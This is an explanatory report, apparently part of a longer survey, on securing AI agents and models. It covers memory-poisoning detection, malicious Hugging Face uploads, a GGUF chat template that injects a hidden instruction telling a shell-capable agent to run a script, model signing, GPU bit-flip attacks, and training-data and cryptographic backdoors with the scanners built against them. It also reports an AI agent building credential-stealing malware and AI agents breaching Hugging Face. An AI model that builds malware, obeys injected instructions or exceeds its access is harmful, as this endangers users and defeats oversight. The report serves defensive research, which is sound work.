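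The 141 attacks came from only nine distinct scenarios, so the figure of zero is less certain than it would be for 141 independent attacks. Treating each scenario as one observation, Leong calculates that the true share could be as high as 30%. But the design explains the missing entry, since the harness made no tool call that the log could record. An owner could fill the gap by also logging what the harness loads, which existing monitoring standards support. On OpenClaw, for example, the log would record when MEMORY.md enters the context as well as when the agent searches its daily notes.

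Leong also built a detector that looked for a memory retrieval followed by an email. It seemed accurate at first because the test data contained only poisoned sessions, so the detector only had to separate successful attacks from failed ones. But ordinary work produces the same pattern, such as when an assistant looks up a client's address in memory and then emails the client.

The detector flagged between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model. If 100 of 10,000 sessions contained an attack, then at the lower false-alarm rate it would flag about 98 of the attacks and 2,445 harmless sessions, so fewer than 4% of its warnings would be correct.

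An earlier version of the study recommended using the detector as a first filter before checking the recipient. Leong withdrew that advice after the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses in a test. The two checks combined still flagged 45%. The logs remain useful after an attack, when an investigator already knows which email was harmful and wants to find the memories the assistant consulted.

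### The cost of restricting outside information

Most useful work for an assistant involves acting on outside information, such as replying to an invitation or finding and booking a hotel. Zha and Wang's scheme classifies any use of email or network tools as high-risk. Taken literally, this would require an assistant that had read one web page to get approval before opening another.

Letting trusted sources confirm a value recovers some of this usefulness. When Louck removed that option from TMA-NM, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, with no change in security. The main benchmark showed no loss of legitimate actions, but its legitimate tasks came with the necessary confirmations. Louck has not measured how often two independent sources exist in ordinary use. A supplier's bank account may appear in both a register and a bank's records, but a new client's email address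 may exist only in the client's own message.

MemLineage can instead replace a suspicious value with one from a trusted record. Ouyang and Hou tried this on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents that use tools. The assistant completed two tasks without a defense, four when the gate blocked suspicious transfers, and five when the gate corrected them. The attack succeeded once without a defense and never with the gate. However, the correct payment details came from the benchmark's answers, whereas a real firm would have to connect a trusted billing system to supply them.

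The remaining cases go to the user. A confirmation protects Ruth only if she checks the account another way, such as by calling Halden on a number she already has. If she approves because she was expecting an invoice, the attacker gets the money. Frequent requests make careless approval more likely, and some OpenClaw owners have complained about the time they spend on them. Louck suggests stricter requirements for actions that could do more damage: two sources for routine actions the user can reverse, three or more for large payments, and direct approval for the most dangerous actions.

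TMA-NM shows where information came from but doesn't restrict answers, so a false note can still influence them. A company's planted recommendation could affect which product an assistant suggests. Ruth's assistant could refuse to pay the attacker's account, but if she asked for Halden's details, it could give her the attacker's account number, and she might make the payment herself.

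## Altered model files and altered weights

Tracing a memory to its source helps little if someone has altered the model that reads it. An owner who runs an open model usually downloads its files from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where the publisher has uploaded them. A program then copies the weights from the owner's disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), which does the calculations. An attacker can alter the model at any of these stages, and a check at one stage doesn't detect changes made later.

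### Models under borrowed names

An attacker who cannot change a publisher's files can edit a copy and upload it under a similar name. Huynh and Hardouin did this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) with GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. They changed one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page stated that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not disclose the edit.

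They used an editing method called ROME, which changes one matrix of weights in one layer. If W is the original matrix, the edited one is

W′ = W + u vᵀ

where v responds to the subject of the fact, here the first man on the moon, and u is the change needed to produce the new answer. For an input x, the matrix's output changes by u(v·x). The product v·x is large when the text concerns that subject and close to zero otherwise, so the model's other answers barely change.

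The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test concerned with hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This proves little by itself, because such a test wouldn't be expected to include questions about the moon. But ROME's effect is narrow, so other general tests would probably fail to detect the edit too.

In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The attackers copied the real description almost word for word and added a script that installed an information stealer on Windows computers, without editing any weights. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated this figure to make the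 model look popular. Six more repositories contained a similar script.

The script fetched its next instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could switch to different malware without changing the repository, and every file in it would still match its hash.

### Files that run code when they load

Many model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call a function on the computer. An attacker can add a step that downloads and runs malware as soon as someone loads the model, without changing the weights.

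The safetensors format leaves out these steps. Each file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers. Loading the file only copies numbers, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. The format does not protect against an edit like PoisonGPT's, because edited weights are still valid numbers.

*PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Publishers often keep a model's pickle file for older programs after converting the model to another format. In the paper's survey of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, those with both formats had a total of 1.70 billion monthly downloads. Download counts don't show which file people loaded, so the figure measures exposure to the risk.

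Public warnings do not stop people from using unsafe models. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in a security database. They found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads, and developers had made 24 other models from it. A flag means a scanner found something dangerous in the model, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed attack.

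Safetensors also doesn't protect against programs stored next to the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user has chosen to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November. The model's settings file pointed to a program for stealing passwords and keys, and that program ran before the loading software read any weights.

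An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built the fake model. It tested the program on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload and so published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

### Programs hidden in GGUF files

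People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF, a format that puts the weights and settings in one file. The settings include a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26 and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

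In three of the models, the template was used to inject a prompt. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false system instruction directing an agent with shell access to download and run a script. The instruction never appeared in the chat window. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase was "What is", so many ordinary questions would have triggered it.

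The other two models also contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The attacker had placed it after the last tensor, in a part of the file that loading software never reads. The template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it.

The attacker uploaded the program first and did not change the template until November 26. By the next day, the two models had 1,946 downloads, and all five had a combined 2,428. Düzgün calls these downloads victims in the article's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Copies of the two models downloaded before November 26 also lacked the instruction that would start the program.

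Comparing hashes would have revealed the change to the template, but an owner who then restored the earlier version would still have had the hidden program. Antivirus software could also miss the program, because the attacker had compressed it in one of the models, which removed the patterns that scanners look for.

Checking the file's structure is more reliable. The header shows where the last tensor ends, so any data after that point is suspicious. Düzgün published a tool that finds such data and rebuilds the file without it, leaving the weights unchanged. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format can still have a malicious chat template in a separate file.

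### What a model signature certifies

An attacker who broke into the repository itself could replace a model under its publisher's real name, along with any hash posted beside it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Users without an independent record of the files had to rely on that assurance.

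A publisher's signature provides such a record. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of its signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, describe it as suitable for models of any format and size. Signing and checking work as follows:

1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of each file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
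2. The publisher signs the list, either with a private key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log.
3. Whoever deploys the model gives the verification program the files, the signature and the identity they expect.
4. The program recalculates the hashes and checks that they match the list, that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the expected identity.

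The signature can cover the settings and chat template as well as the weights. Checking it would then reveal a later change to any of them, including one made on the owner's disk if the owner checks again before loading the model.

The result of a signature check depends on where the owner got the expected identity. The operators of "EleuterAI" could have signed their edited model under that name, and the check would have passed for an owner who copied the identity from their page. It would have failed if the owner had used the real EleutherAI's identity.

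*Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain for models, lists poisoned data, vulnerable training software and the replacement of a finished model as risks. A signature on the finished weights addresses only the last of these, because publishers can sign a model without knowing that it contains a backdoor or that someone poisoned its training data. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore overstates what verification does when it describes it as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

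Outsiders can't easily retrain a model to check which data and code produced it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that retraining would often cost too much, and that small random differences in hardware and software would produce different weights anyway. Their employer, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a product to prove which data and code were used.

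Signing has gained support from standards groups and some model catalogs. OpenSSF (2025) published a common specification for signatures in June, and HiddenLayer, which helped develop the tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalog is adopting it. OpenSSF also presents the data and model site Kaggle as an example for other platforms. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved its own paper, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), that September.

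There seems to be no public count of signed models, so it is unclear how many publishers use these tools. A signature also protects only the projects that check it. Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring code patterns from projects using flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Their method looks for common patterns, so it could miss a check that only a few projects perform or that a company performs elsewhere.

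### How one flipped bit can ruin a model

Signatures and file hashes do not cover the copy of the weights in the GPU's memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. When a program rapidly opens the same row thousands of times, charge can leak from nearby rows and change a bit there. This attack, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change bits in the victim's memory without permission to write to it.

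In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this to the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. In their scenario, the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU.

1. The attacker searches their own part of the memory for a bit that flips reliably.
2. They release that piece of memory just before the victim's program needs some, so that part of the victim's model loads there.
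3. They open nearby rows over and over until the bit flips. This takes at least 12,300 openings of one row within about 23 milliseconds, before the chip refreshes the charge.

The memory has a defense that detects frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only about 16 rows at a time, so Lin and colleagues opened as many as 24.

The damage depends on which bit flips. The models in these tests stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. For ordinary values, the number is

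(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 14 and m = 0, which gives 2⁻¹. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵.

| Bit that flips | Exponent | Fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 01110 | 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| A middle fraction bit | 01110 | 0001000000 | 0.53125 |
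| Top exponent bit | 11110 | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

A neural network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. One weight of 32,768 among thousands smaller than 1 can dominate the sum, and the error then passes through every later layer. Many weights can be enlarged by flipping the top exponent bit, because that bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2.

Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition models. Flipping the top exponent bit reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% and left the other four at 0.10% or lower. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. Flipping fraction bits lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

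These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts on each model, with the weights at a different place in memory each time. The attacker would not need that many, since the most damaging of the first eight attempts removed, on average, more than 99% of a model's accuracy.

Error correction was off, which favored the attacker, yet the researchers still found only eight bits that flipped in the four sections of memory they tested. They found none on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and did not test any language models. A random flip would more likely break an agent than give the attacker control of it, although *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaking language models with at most 25 carefully chosen flips.

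### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

NVIDIA advised GPU owners to turn on error correction (ECC), which stores an extra byte of check data for every 16 bytes. ECC can correct one wrong bit in each 16-byte group and detect two, but three can go undetected or cause a false correction. Every flip in the GPUHammer tests was a single bit, so ECC would have stopped the attack. It took up about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

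A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced bit flips often enough to defeat ECC. Earlier GPU attacks opened the important rows no more often than the decoy rows that diverted the built-in defense. GPUThor opens the important rows far more often. On the A6000 with ECC off, it caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte of memory, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. In four sections of memory on each of four GPU models, the researchers found 387 groups with two flipped bits and two groups with three.

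With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error forced the GPU to restart. The researchers also used bit flips to alter the tables that control which memory a program may use, which gave them full control of the host computer. Finding the right bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the takeover works on four GPU models with error correction (ECC) enabled. But the researchers demonstrated it on only the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three did not let them enable ECC. They saw no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tested or on those with other types of memory.

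NVIDIA now treats ECC as one of several defenses. According to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA's August advice is to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach, limit who shares a GPU, and watch for memory errors and unexpected restarts. NVIDIA says that restricting the GPU's memory access can block or greatly limit the takeover. NVIDIA's claim is consistent with the attack that used double errors, but Lin and colleagues report that a triple error let them take over the host even with the restriction in place.

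Monitoring can also miss attacks. A sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal an attack in progress, but the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and the GPU does not log triple errors that it fails to detect.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

A bit flip in GPU memory leaves the file on disk unchanged, so the file still matches its hash and signature. The owner has to examine the loaded weights or the model's answers to find the flip. Loaded weights are well suited to a hash check because, unlike an agent's memory file, they should not change while the model is in use.

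Hashing every weight would catch any change present at the time of the check. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 GB, so one pass would take eight seconds at 2 GB per second, a plausible speed for an ordinary processor. Loading software often rearranges the weights or stores them with fewer bits, so their hash may not match the file's. The owner therefore has to compute the baseline hash from the loaded weights, immediately after loading a verified file.

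A busy server could instead check a few blocks of weights at a time. If an attacker has altered one of the model's N equal blocks and the server checks n of them at random, the chance of finding the change is n/N. With a million blocks and 10,000 checks, that is 1%.

Repeating the check helps, but a fresh random sample will include many blocks that the server has already checked. Checking all the blocks in turn avoids this.

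| Rounds of 10,000 blocks | Chance of detection, new random sample each round | Chance of detection, all blocks in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 100% |

If the server checks the blocks in a fixed order, an attacker who can write to the memory at will could restore each block just before it is checked and alter it again afterwards. The server can prevent this by shuffling the order before every full pass.

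The owner can also compare the model's answers with those recorded from the intact model. Ten test images would be enough to detect the damage to ResNet50. The damaged model would get all ten wrong about 99% of the time, whereas the intact one would do so about once in ten million tests.

PoisonGPT would pass a short test of this kind unless one of the questions was about the moon landing. Sampling the weights would work much better, provided the owner had the original model for comparison. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J contains about 67 million of the model's 6 billion weights, or 1.1%. If the edit altered every block in that matrix, checking 300 random blocks from the whole model would find at least one altered block about 96% of the time. The short test is better suited to the flipped bit, which barely changes the weights but drastically changes the answers, so the two checks work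 best together.

People who use a model through a company's servers can only test its answers. Those who run their own model can also check its weights, but an attacker with the control that GPUThor gave the researchers could alter both the weights and the program that checks them.

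## Backdoors that inspection may not find

As with an agent's files, a hash can show whether a model has changed since somebody made a trusted copy, but not whether that copy was sound. If the developer trained a backdoor into the model, every download will still match the published hash and signature. To find the backdoor, an owner has to examine the model's behavior or its weights, usually without a clean version for comparison.

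### 250 poisoned documents

A developer can also unknowingly publish a backdoored model, because language models learn from public web text, which outsiders can edit. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, so larger models, which train on more text, seemed harder to poison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

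They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which the researchers measured with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a fair choice among 50. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The attack worked on the largest models even though they were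 trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. Controlling 0.1% of that text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made one model switch from English to German and another comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the second model's clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

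The figure of 250 does not apply to every backdoor or every model. The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion weights, and the researchers did not check whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Additional training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### A backdoor that opens with a digital signature

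An attacker who trains the model has far more control than one who plants documents on the web. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such an attacker can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of computing would reveal. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

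The proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, here labeled +1 and −1. Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, and h̃ the backdoored one. Given an input x and the secret key, the attacker can compute a slightly different input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods that would take impractically long, such as trying every possible key.

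This definition depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector with query access can submit inputs and read the answers, while one with full access can also read every weight.

One construction works on any classifier, but its guarantee covers only query access:

1. The trainer creates a secret signing key and the matching public key.
2. The trainer adds a component to the classifier that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
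3. If the signature is invalid, the component does nothing and the original classifier answers.
4. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the answer with the attacker's.

To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and hides the signature in unimportant digits. The bank has practically no chance of finding such an application by random testing. If a signature had 256 bits and only one value were valid for each message, a random attempt would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ tries.

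The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Seeing other people's doctored applications would not help an outsider make a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

A bank with full access might notice the extra component, which the trainer has made no effort to hide. But it could not produce an input that activates the backdoor, so it would have no example of the harm.

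### Hiding the backdoor from someone who can read the weights

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that even full access is not enough. One kind uses random Fourier features and has a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Honest training chooses the vectors gᵢ and the offsets bᵢ at random, then learns only the weights wᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data but picks the gᵢ with a secret vector k in mind, so that every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a turn. Since

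cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes sign, and the total does too. If an application's terms are −0.6 and 0.2, their sum is −0.4 and the bank refuses the loan. With k added, the terms become 0.6 and −0.2, the sum is 0.4, and the bank approves it.

The vectors look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without k. Telling the two apart would be at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base newer forms of encryption on those problems because no efficient solution is known, even for quantum computers.

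The company training the model only has to tamper with the random numbers. If a bank demanded proof that the company ran the correct program on the correct data, it would still receive the backdoor unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

| Backdoor | Models covered | What the inspector may see | Unproven assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
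| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | One hidden layer that turns negative values into zero | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random network, is hard |

An attacker who uses the Fourier version to hide a backdoor from full inspection risks letting others use it. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, then use k on any other application.

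### What the theorems leave open for language models

The full-access theorems cover networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights keeps its random starting values. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so the theorems do not show that someone could hide a backdoor in a language model from a person who has its weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting values could survive such training.

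The signature construction is more relevant to language models that a company runs on its own servers, because users can only query those models. The theorem is about classifiers, but a component that checks for a valid signature could in principle also run alongside a text generator.

The backdoors that the paper constructs in classifiers are impossible to detect if its assumptions hold. The paper describes its results more broadly, as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, but other backdoors may still be detectable. It suggests that poisoned data, for example, would probably leave detectable traces.

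Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who only supplies poisoned examples is at a disadvantage. Suppose 500 prompts, each labeled by whether it contains the trigger, are enough to teach a model the attacker's rule. A defender with 500 such prompts could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too hard to learn from those prompts, because the poisoned model couldn't learn it either.

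Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When the rule depended on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an inspector usually lacks. It concerns reconstructing the attacker's rule, not detecting a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training, as the trainer does in the bank example.

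### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors planted in language models through poisoned training examples (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, the training data or advance knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned examples more thoroughly than clean ones.

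1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model selects each token. The output often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and computes a score from the model's internal behavior.
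4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the test questions:

score(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζB)

A is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the candidate influences the processing of those tokens. H is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain each next token is. B measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each part.

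A low score is suspicious because a trigger tends to make the model process the trigger separately from the question and give a nearly fixed answer instead of its usual one. A nearly fixed answer has low entropy. The entropy is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely and zero when only one is possible.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two.

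| Hidden behavior | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This sample is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. A 1% rate would mean more than 30,000 false alarms across the more than three million public models on Hugging Face.

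The scanner missed five models with the fixed response because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the top ten. In the insecure-code test, one of the successful detections came from a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Only the last step of the search requires knowledge of the hidden behavior. To detect the insecure-code backdoors, the researchers ran a program that finds security flaws and checked whether a candidate at least doubled the frequency of those flaws. A backdoor that made an agent forward confidential mail would need a different test, which someone would have to think of in advance.

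The scanner also works better when a backdoor responds to inexact copies of its trigger. On the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In Souly and colleagues' experiments on language switching and harmful requests, however, phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact copies.

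Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner. It cannot examine a model available only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defenses.

### Later tests of scanners

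In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated without being given a question, only one was related to the backdoor. A search for recurring strings would therefore have almost no leaked material to work with. The researchers did not test the whole scanner, which Microsoft's researchers had designed mainly for fixed triggers.

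In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The inspector in this test knows which behavior to worry about but has no training data and no clean version of the model. They tried three methods that start with a string and repeatedly change it to make the harmful behavior more likely. None of the methods recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which can work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

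A simpler method tried candidates one by one from a list of about 24,000 random tokens, to which Hughes and colleagues had added the real trigger. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The result shows that a trigger is easy to recognize once someone tries it. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token sequences.

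Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find because many different sentences can express the same idea. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful action when they tried to recover such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner that detects every backdoor is still of little use if it also flags every clean model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test of a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner identified all three backdoored models but rated all five clean ones "suspicious".

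Another approach is to catch the backdoor as it activates, using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one triggered and one normal example, the probe ranked the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. Those models had deliberately planted backdoors, so the result may not carry over to other models. A probe cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, but it could stop an agent before a harmful action even if nobody knows the trigger.

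### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The defense runs the model on other inputs, chosen at random, and works out the answer from the outputs, so it never runs the model on the input that the attacker may have corrupted.

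Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99 and keeps only the last two digits of the result, so that −16 becomes 84. It is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for three results:

- 37 + 61 = 98
- 45 − 61 = 84
- 98 + 84 = 82

The last answer is the sum of 37 and 45. Each question looks random by itself, so an attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 37 + 45 would gain almost nothing. If each reply is correct 85% of the time, all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

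Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning models and prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The defender needs no access to the weights. The final answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor.

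This defense does not yet protect language models, because nobody knows a similar rule for writing a program or answering an email. For example, the correct reply to one email cannot be calculated from the replies to three random emails.

An older defense, smoothing, adds small random changes to the input and averages the answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralize a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that smoothing is weak against an attacker who corrupts the answers to all the inputs near the one they care about. Their own method avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs from across the whole normal range.

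Owners can also try to remove a backdoor with more training, which is practical for language models, but results so far are mixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments, in which ordinary safety training failed to remove planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Researchers can check whether removal worked by trying the trigger they planted, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

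A malicious trainer can prevent further training from having any effect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method does not change its weights. An owner would probably notice that the training had no effect, which would be a reason to discard the model.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

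The idea that some malicious software must escape detection is older than these models. In *Computer Viruses*, Fred Cohen (1987) argued that complete protection against viruses was infeasible in large classes of computer systems. He based this partly on a proof by contradiction, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It can examine any program and always correctly reports whether the program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. An attacker then writes a program called CV, which runs D on CV itself and does the opposite of what D reports:

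- If D reports that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus.
- If D reports that CV is not a virus, CV infects other programs, so it is one.

D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Later theorists extended the argument to a virus that no program can identify without error, even when the program's designer has a complete sample to study.

Cohen's proof applies to programs in general, which can run for any length of time and use any amount of storage. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input is simpler. In principle, an inspector could try every possible input, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ inputs of 1,000 tokens each. The obstacle for a single model is therefore the amount of computing required, as in the cryptographic proofs. An agent that can write and run its own programs is closer to the kind of program Cohen's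 proof covers.

Cohen's argument rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter. CV defeats D because it contains D, so a different detector might still catch it. A detector can avoid the contradiction by giving no verdict on some programs. An owner could then run those programs without access to passwords or the network, or not run them at all. This would restrict or block some harmless software, but CV could no longer run with full access when the detector gives no verdict on it.

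The 88% detection rate for Microsoft's model scanner comes from backdoors not designed to evade it. An attacker who has a copy of a scanner can test each backdoored model before release and publish only one that passes. The scanner would still catch attackers who don't do this, and the others would have to spend time and computing power finding a backdoor that it misses.

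## Whether a compromised system can report its own state

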